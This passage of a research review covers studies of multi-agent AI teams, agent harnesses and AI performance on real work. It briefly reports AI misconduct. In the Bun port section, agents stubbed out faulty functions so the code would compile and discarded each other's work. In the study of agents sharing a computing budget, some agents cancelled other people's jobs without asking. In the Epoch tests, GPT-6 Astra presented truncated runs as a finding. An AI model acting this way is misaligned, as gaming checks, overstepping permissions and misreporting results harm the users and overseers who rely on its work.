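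Review can even make an answer worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a team was estimating a probability and criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, agents worked one after the other, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

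### When a team beats one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, a planner with workers, agents that debate as equals, and a planner whose workers also talk to each other. They tested these arrangements with up to nine models on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget. The table gives the highest and lowest changes they report for a team, relative to one agent's score.

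| Tasks | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, using a team with a planner and workers raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent searched news and company filings one after the other and covered too little material, while a team could search them in parallel. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup, inventory and crafting to separate agents, even though the recipe was quick to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

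Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower the score once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Teams may still be useful with current models, which are well above that level on many benchmarks, because the study gave teams and single agents the same budget. A team of four had to share the steps that one agent could have used alone, whereas a company usually adds agents to use more computing power or finish sooner. The study therefore shows when dividing a fixed budget helps, but it is weaker evidence about increasing the budget. It also tested older models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks each.

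Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that a planner limited this to 4.4 times. Both figures are estimates from the logs of how much extra work poor coordination caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent.

Larger teams also cost more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that total token use kept rising as teams grew on several web development tasks, while tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that. These figures don't measure the quality of the software.

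The best-known study of why teams of agents fail is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They read more than 200 logs from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Their later dataset has 1,642 logs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three main groups of failures: 42% were problems in how the task or the agents' roles were specified, 37% were misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, and 21% were missing or poor checks of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that these groups match three places to put a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test for whether the job is finished.

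*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes a passage in which Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures. They reasoned that even an organisation of capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. The shares of failures alone cannot prove this, because they show where failures appeared, not what would have prevented them. A better model might write clearer instructions for its workers or check the result without being told to.

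### Problems that no agent takes on

Two studies from late 2026 used much stronger models, and their teams still had trouble.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one programming agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of the cases in the test data means treating at least 27 patients in 100 at $4,000 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445 (calculated here). The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

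A stronger model does not reliably make a team of agents safer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

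The teams seem to have done worse because nobody looked after the program as a whole. Each programmer finished an assigned part, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average. The gap fell to about 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the behaviours from the logs and had to support each label with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels. This explanation fits the news task less well.

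Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for them, with permission to change any file. This supports Cemri and colleagues' view that structure matters, but the gap arose only because the work had been divided.

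*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people, as they might if every employee had an assistant, and compares them with a single coordinating agent that serves everyone. The study has 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and each has an agent that can message the others. In another, agents for patients with urgent problems compete for appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

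| Setting | Model | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 30 | 64 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Software changes before a deadline | Opus 5 | 81 | 92 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic appointments | Opus 5 | 71 | 84 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 65 | 74 |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. When the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. At the clinic, agents often offered patients a later date or a place on the waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5's agents did 11.5 points better there when they could not message each other.

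Part of the coordinator's advantage comes from receiving everyone's requests in one context window. But when Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. These rates are higher than either coordinator's, though the coordinators ran without these instructions. The models could evidently do the work, so the limit in this case was how the team was set up.

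### How 64 agents ported Bun in 11 days

Large teams of agents have also done work that no single agent could have finished as quickly. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. He wanted to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error, and thought that a small team of engineers would need a full year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did it in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

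1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They then translated all 1,448 files. For each one, an agent wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
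4. The new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors. The harness saved them in a list and shared them among 64 agents.
5. The agents ran Bun's existing tests, and each failure became a new task. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and the tests later passed on all six platforms.

The project had several false starts. Within about two minutes of starting the full translation, agents began to hide or discard each other's unfinished work because they were all running version-control commands in the same folder. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents among four copies of the code. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner gave the reviewers a rule against elaborate excuses for workarounds. For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and corrected the process instead of the code.

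So the 11-day port consisted of thousands of short tasks, each checked several times, rather than one agent's long run. If each of the 6,502 changes the agents saved had a 1% chance of containing a bug, there would be about 65 bugs. One check that caught nine in ten would leave six or seven, and three independent checks of that quality would probably leave none. The writer and the reviewers were all Claude, so the reviews were not fully independent, but the compiler and the tests did not share the model's blind spots.

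Similarly, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Nobody has repeated either project with a weaker model, a single agent or no tests, so we can only estimate how much the model, the use of multiple agents and the tests each contributed. In Bun's case, orchestration mainly made the work faster. One agent working at the same pace would have needed up to about 700 days to do what 64 agents did in 11. Orchestration also improved quality, since the reviewers caught serious bugs in code that compiled without errors.

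The stronger model probably made the project possible. Bun's tests and the Rust compiler had existed for years, but until Sumner tried the new model, the plan was to stay with Zig and enforce stricter coding rules. Sumner did not expect the experiment to work and changed course only when a large share of the tests passed after a few days.

The model and the orchestration would not have been enough without the automatic tests, though. Bun's tests contain about a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked on the new version without translation. The old program also served as a complete specification, so the agents never had to guess what the new one should do. Few jobs come with such thorough tests and such a complete specification. The wholesaler could write code to check that each quote adds up and uses current prices, but not that the buyer will find the offer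 attractive. Long runs are most likely to succeed where software can detect most of the important mistakes. A large team of agents saves less time when people must do more of the checking by hand.

### When the early plan is wrong

Porting software has a fixed goal, but research and many business projects change direction as people learn more. If a planner sets the wrong goal, later agents receive it as an instruction, often without the evidence behind it, and may work hard on something nobody needs. Letting agents change the goal freely is also risky, because an agent may drop a difficult goal after finding a real problem with it or just after failing to reach it.

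*Argus* (2026) presents a system designed for this situation. A manager keeps track of the goal, a planner chooses the next piece of work, an engineer does it, and a reviewer usually decides whether it is finished. Agents may change the working goal, but only with recorded evidence and the manager's or user's approval. The system records failed attempts so that later agents can see why an approach was abandoned.

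In one Argus project, agents were looking for a new research method to write a paper about. The search failed, and the system went back to an earlier stage seven times before turning the project into a study of negative results, based on 4,500 rows of data. If the original plan had been binding, the later agents would have had to keep searching or present a weak method as a success. The Argus team did not run the same project with a fixed plan, so the benefit of being able to change the plan is plausible but unmeasured. All six Argus paper projects produced a manuscript ready to submit, which does not show that the papers were good.

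On SWE-Bench Pro, where the goal is fixed and tests can check the answer, Argus solved about 78% of the tasks, while a simpler baseline, Direct Copilot, solved 59%. Argus used 1.41 times as many tokens. Its reviewer rejected the work on 43 of the 731 tasks, and 34 of those later passed the official tests. Even if all 34 would otherwise have failed, these rejections explain less than 5 points of the 19-point gap, so the rest must come from other differences between the two systems.

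## What still goes wrong when the agent has the tools and information it needs?

A reviewing agent is useful only if it can tell good work from bad. Several groups have given agents the files and software for real jobs and had people judge the results. The agents often handed in work with serious faults they had not noticed. These tests remove many obstacles outside the model, so they are the main evidence that weaknesses in the model itself limit what AI achieves.

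### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI has repeatedly tried to hand its own work to AI. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first attempt, in early 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

In the next, larger test, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task. No one helped the models, so in one respect the test was harder than a first week at work, when a new employee can ask a colleague.

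Epoch graded the results against the checklists it would use for an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

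The most telling mistake came in a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so they returned no answer in 22% of the runs. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It needed to ask why so many answers were missing. It did not lack information about Epoch or access to a tool, since it had designed the experiment and had the results.

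Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. They did better at coding and data analysis.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

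No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch leaves out tasks that models can already do. It had dropped one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

An agent that averages 82% can also finish far fewer tasks than that score suggests. Suppose a checklist has 20 items and an agent meets each with probability q, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is q^20, or about 2% when q is 0.82 and 54% when q is 0.97. In practice the items are not independent, and the last ones are probably the hardest. But the calculation shows why an agent can improve for a long time without finishing any more tasks and then start finishing many of them. Hong and colleagues expect roughly this pattern.

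### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's November tests point to a similar weakness. The models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The models are getting better at judgement tasks too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear that bar and still not be one METR's staff would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like these, where people have to judge the results.

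Epoch and METR separately reached similar conclusions, but both are small organisations that evaluate AI. Their results show that models are weak at designing experiments about AI. The results are weaker evidence about models' judgement in sales or law. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, but people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

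### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which covers a much wider range of work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each project comes with the client's brief, every file needed for the job, and the work the freelancer delivered. The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client.

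Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent met this standard on only 2.5% of projects. Scores have since risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
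| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure from comparisons that Anthropic published. In the same comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 21.3% of projects and GPT-6 Astra passed 20.8%.

Some of the rise by July came from better software around the model. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer models ran in Claude Code or Codex with an added tool for operating the screen, more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, playing a demanding client, opened the files and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both had this set-up, and their pass rates were 8.3% and 15.8%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50,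 mainly because its tokens cost more. Changing the model therefore seems to have nearly doubled the pass rate.

The failures in July were often visible only on close inspection. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5 produced a much better picture than earlier models, but it rounded off the stone's prongs in a way that looked unprofessional. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, made with an image generator, that was supposed to show the 3D model of the room. The model itself was misshapen and had no surface textures.

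The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken freelancers longer, which is why the Center for AI Safety does not calculate time horizons from the index. Agents finished some hours-long jobs in minutes but could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. If small errors accumulating over many steps caused most of the failures, agents should have failed more often on long projects, unless those projects happened to be of kinds that suit AI.

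Success is rarer when the agent has to assemble the facts itself. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects lasting several weeks. The evidence is scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. The information was in the files, but the agents had to find it, so these failures mix weak searching with weak judgement.

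### Sorting the failures by cause

An example from tax advice shows how hard it can be to tell why an agent failed. In one of the 50 simulated tax jobs in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client called Anna asks whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. She moved out in August 2024. To avoid tax on up to $250,000 of the profit, she must have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that either date would qualify, but did not mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027.

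This looks like poor judgement, because the agent had the date and evidently knew the rule. It could also be the result of a missing instruction, since Anna had not asked about later dates and a firm could have told the agent to warn clients about any deadline that might affect them.

Most of the other failures also have more than one plausible explanation. The table uses this report's own sorting into five causes: missing information, broken tools, lost state (the agent losing track of earlier work), poor judgement, and unchecked work. The percentages come from Scale Labs and are shares of failed freelance projects. They seem to describe the agents of 2025.

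| Failure | Likeliest cause | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off runs reported as a finding | Work left unchecked | Poor judgement about what the data meant |
| Cluttered chart | Poor judgement | Missing information about house style |
| First attempts kept in research tasks | Work left unchecked | Poor judgement about what to pursue |
| Evaluation designs that staff could not use | Poor judgement | Missing information about what staff needed |
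| Tax deadline not mentioned | Poor judgement | Missing instruction |
| Amateurish freelance work (45.6%) | Poor judgement | Lack of skill with the software |
| Missing or unfinished parts (35.7%) | Work left unchecked | Broken tools, or a budget that ran out |
| Corrupt, empty or wrong files (17.6%) | Broken tools | Work left unchecked |
| Contradictions between files (14.8%) | Lost state | Work left unchecked |

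Missing information is never the most likely cause of failure here because the researchers chose tasks that largely ruled it out. Scale Labs, for example, excluded projects with incomplete files. In a company where nobody has connected the agent to the mail system, missing information could easily be the most common cause. The table covers the failures that remain after someone has dealt with most of the other problems, so it can't show what share of failures in ordinary work comes from the model.

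Five of the nine rows include unchecked work. A better harness can fix part of this by requiring a review or testing whether a file opens. The Center for AI Safety added its critic because agents were too optimistic about their own output, and found that it improved results. But if models prefer their own output to better work by people, as Hong found, some bad work will pass no matter how often the same model reviews it.

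*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, attributes most failures to execution and orchestration. These labels do not settle whether the harness is at fault, because an agent working alone decides for itself what to do next and when to stop. If it takes steps in a bad order, the model may have chosen badly or the harness may have given it no plan to follow.

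These labels are also less reliable than the precise percentages make them look. Scale Labs reports that its evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but this figure doesn't measure agreement on why a project failed. The four shares add up to 113.7%, so some projects had several faults, and nobody knows which of those a client would have accepted. The people or models that assign the labels also see only the finished work or a log of the steps. As with the studies of agent teams, a label records where a failure showed up, which may be several steps after the mistake that caused it.

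Researchers can't leave the judging to a model either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened both versions of a project in the real applications, and adjusted the judge's threshold until it agreed with people on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, while people passed them on only 6.3% and 8.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, but this one was weak at the same software skills as the agents it was grading. It is still useful for tracking progress because it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

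Changing one suspected cause and rerunning the task gives better evidence of why an agent failed than labels do. Experiments in earlier sections did this, and their results differed. Clinic agents' success rate rose from mediocre to over 90% once researchers told them how to handle urgent calls, so they had lacked instructions more than ability. Investment banking agents also improved when they were given the conventions an experienced banker would know. But when GPT-5.6 Luna was given exactly the passages that revealed a user's preferences, it still answered three in ten questions wrong. Nobody has run this kind of experiment on most of the failures in the table.

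### Is it intelligence, training or unwritten standards?

People who do a job well follow many unwritten rules. They know that a board wants one chart instead of six, or that a tax client expects a warning. If agents fail mainly because nobody gave them these rules, a company could fix much of the problem by writing them down. The failures would then support the organisation claim.

This explanation fits Anna's case well but the cluttered chart less well, because Epoch had shown the model many examples of its style, and people often learn a style from examples without being told the rules. It hardly fits GPT-6 Astra's experiment, because any researcher, in any organisation, should find out why a fifth of the answers are missing before drawing conclusions from them. Writing rules down also has a practical limit, because managers cannot write an instruction against a fault they cannot describe.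 Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining weaknesses of the best models are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe.

Another explanation is that developers train models mostly on work that software can grade. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as when choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

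Models have become very good at work with checkable answers, including some accounting tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI. Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified, well-defined versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%, which was higher than the best models of early 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under 10 minutes. The accountants' low average shows that people also miss professional standards, and that a model can fail Epoch's checklist and still do better than some of the people a company might hire.

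Developers could use a model to grade other kinds of work, but this is risky because the automated judge of freelance projects accepted more than twice as many projects as people did. A model trained on such a judge's grades would learn to make work that looks finished, whether or not it is. For example, a judge that never opened the 3D file would have given full marks to GPT-5.5's bathroom picture.

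However, the contrast between accounting and research design does not show whether training or unwritten standards matter more. Well-defined tasks are easy to grade because their standards are written down, so both explanations predict that models will do well at accounting exercises and badly at designing experiments. To separate the two explanations, researchers need tasks that are easy to grade but have no written standards, or the reverse.

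Scoring philosophical arguments comes fairly close to such a task, because it needs little outside context and software cannot easily mark the answer. The models' poor results there favour training, rather than unwritten standards, as the explanation, although philosophers also have unstated views about what makes an argument good.

The strategy card game Slay the Spire helps test the third explanation, that models are not yet intelligent enough. The game has a clear goal and keeps score, so neither unwritten standards nor the difficulty of grading can explain a loss. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty, so it can evidently operate the game. At the highest difficulty, it won 17% and the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models may have had little training on this game, and few employees are as good at their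 jobs as top players are at Slay the Spire. Still, the models seem short of something like planning or foresight, even when they have the tools and information they need.

If general intelligence were what mattered, models with equal scores on a broad set of benchmarks should do equally well at real work. The table compares models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with their results on the Remote Labor Index and on Epoch's own tasks.

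| Model | Capabilities Index | Freelance projects passed | Epoch's checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 174 | 41.3% | about 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | close to Fable 5.2 | | 65% |

The first four rows fit the prediction. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 have the same index score and did almost equally well on freelance work, and Fable 5.2 is ahead on everything. GPT-6.2 Astra does not fit, because it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the index but met 17 points fewer of Epoch's checklist items. Luck could explain part of that gap if the November round had as few tasks as the October one, and a difference in harness could explain another part. The rest would have to come from something that benchmarks measure poorly, most likely training, since two companies can reach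 the same benchmark scores while putting very different amounts of effort into training their models for work that only a person can grade.

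## Do better models make the surrounding software unnecessary?

Training can also give a model abilities that its harness used to supply. If that keeps happening, the next model may make a company's year of work on improving its harness pointless. The harness would then still limit AI, but only temporarily.

### How trained reasoning replaced step-by-step prompting

Step-by-step reasoning is the best precedent for a better model replacing the software around it. After prompts that asked for such reasoning proved useful, developers built software that called a model repeatedly to draft, criticise and revise an answer. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and users no longer needed much of that software.

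In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, said that engineers had put a lot of work into systems that made many calls to GPT-4o. Reasoning models then did the same job without those systems, often better. Brown expects most other scaffolds to become unnecessary too, because "the ideal harness is no harness", and advises developers not to spend six months on something they may throw away six months later. He objects to software that makes up for weak reasoning, but not to a tool that lets a chess-playing model check whether a move is legal.

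Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain made a similar forecast about teams of agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they expect developers to stop coordinating agents with elaborate prompts and instead train them to work together.

*PATS* (2026) measured this kind of absorption within a single training run. At five points in the run, the researchers tested the model with and without a fixed library of written skills. In relative terms, the library raised the success rate by 38% at the start, 49% after ten training steps, and only 3.5% after 40. The gain may have shrunk partly because scores were near the maximum, and each test used only about 30 tasks.

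### The reply that harder work needs new software

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described how one harness for building complete applications from a short request changed over three models.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it was running out of context. The harness therefore cleared the context from time to time and started a new agent with handover notes. Opus 4.5 mostly lost the habit, so Rajasekaran removed the resets.
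2. The harness also made the model build one feature at a time. Opus 4.6 could work coherently for over two hours without this, so that rule went too.
3. The planning agent stayed, because without it the model built less ambitious applications.
4. A separate agent that tried out the finished program also stayed, though Opus 4.6 no longer needed it for easier work. In a music program, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

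Rajasekaran concluded that the range of interesting harness designs "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves". This conclusion is based on one developer's experience with a few expensive runs. In the first comparison, with Opus 4.5, the full harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) predicts that people will soon use "language model" to mean what they now call a scaffold. If so, users would still depend on the scaffold but would no longer notice it.

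The two sides agree that individual features go out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns developers that the assumptions built into a harness about what a model cannot do "grow stale". But if Brown is right, harnesses should help less and less on every kind of work, whereas if Rajasekaran is right, they should help less on old tasks and keep helping on tasks that the new models find hard.

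### On familiar tasks, harnesses add less

Measuring a harness's benefit in percentage points can make it look less useful than it is. Suppose a harness doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model that succeeded 10% of the time would rise to 18%, one at 50% would rise to 67%, and one at 95% would rise only to 97%, even though the odds doubled in all three cases.

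*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, a spread of 15.6 points. The spread fell to 4.4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

These figures come from different sources, with different reasoning settings and budgets. The second range also combines two models, with 73.2% for Opus 4 and 77.6% for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5 alone, the published scores differ by 0.8 or 6.5 points, depending on how much reasoning the model did and whether the comparison includes the vendor's own harness.

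*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using public leaderboard results for the same two harnesses across several Claude models. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the odds of success in the harness with more tools divided by the odds in the other.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Harness with more tools | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
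| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 1.31 |

The gain falls by nearly half in percentage points. The odds show that part of this drop is a real decline and part occurs because scores are approaching 100%.

Hu and colleagues also ran ten models themselves, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, on 300 repair tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-swe-agent fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (eight tasks) with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 34.3% to 33.7% with the strongest. A complicated harness may be too hard for a weak model to use and unnecessary for a strong one. Dan and colleagues later found that many tasks in this benchmark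 rejected correct patches, so the highest achievable score was lower than it seemed, and the strongest models were closer to it than they appeared.

Small gaps like these could also be luck. To check, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same model in the same harness. In the median case, switching harness changed the result on 13% of 45 hard repair tasks, and repeating the run in the same harness changed the same share.

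Liu and Han also ran four models on a larger set of mostly easier tasks in three harnesses. Averaged over repeated runs, the gap between the best and worst harness was about 4 and 9 points for the two weaker models and about 2 points for the two stronger ones, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. The 9-point gap seems to come from a simple fault in OpenCode, which did not continue responses that had reached the length limit, as one Qwen model's often did.

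Adding more software around a model can make its results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on chains of coding requests, in which each request built on the code from the last. No model completed more chains in any of three richer harnesses than in the simpler mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was up to 29 percentage points lower in the richer harnesses, and its regression rate, which measures damage to code that already worked, rose from 26% to between 36% and 62%.

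### On harder tasks, the gains often return

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on difficult command-line tasks, harnesses still made a large difference for the leading models of early 2026. Guo and colleagues found that scores varied across harnesses by 14 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The range for the older GPT-5 was 16 points, so there is no sign that the variation is shrinking with newer models. But different teams submitted these results with different set-ups, and more teams submit results for popular models, which tends to widen the range.

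Hu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they ran the same ten models on other tasks too. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. The pattern reversed there, with weaker models doing no better in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent and only the newest ones consistently gaining from it. The researchers then added features to mini-swe-agent one at a time.

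| Harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| With tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| With helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| With a shortened history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| With all the added features | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The full set of features raised Qwen3.7-Max's input tokens by only 16%, so the extra tokens probably explain little of its gain. The agent seems to have used its effort better. When it had to recreate jq, a program for processing data, in mini-swe-agent, it ran the original 133 times without covering the main functions and passed 25% of the tests. With the added features, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%.

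A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Starace tested three harnesses with five models on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. On the harder level, the most capable model gained the most from the harness, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend on it less.

Some of these gains may not last. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that several scaffolds around Codex raised scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. One asked the agent to stop and report any difficulty before going on. The scaffolds that scored higher also cost more on average, so the agents may have done better simply because they reasoned more. GPT-6 Astra now scores near-perfectly on these games, so such scaffolds can add almost nothing there.

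### Models small enough for a laptop

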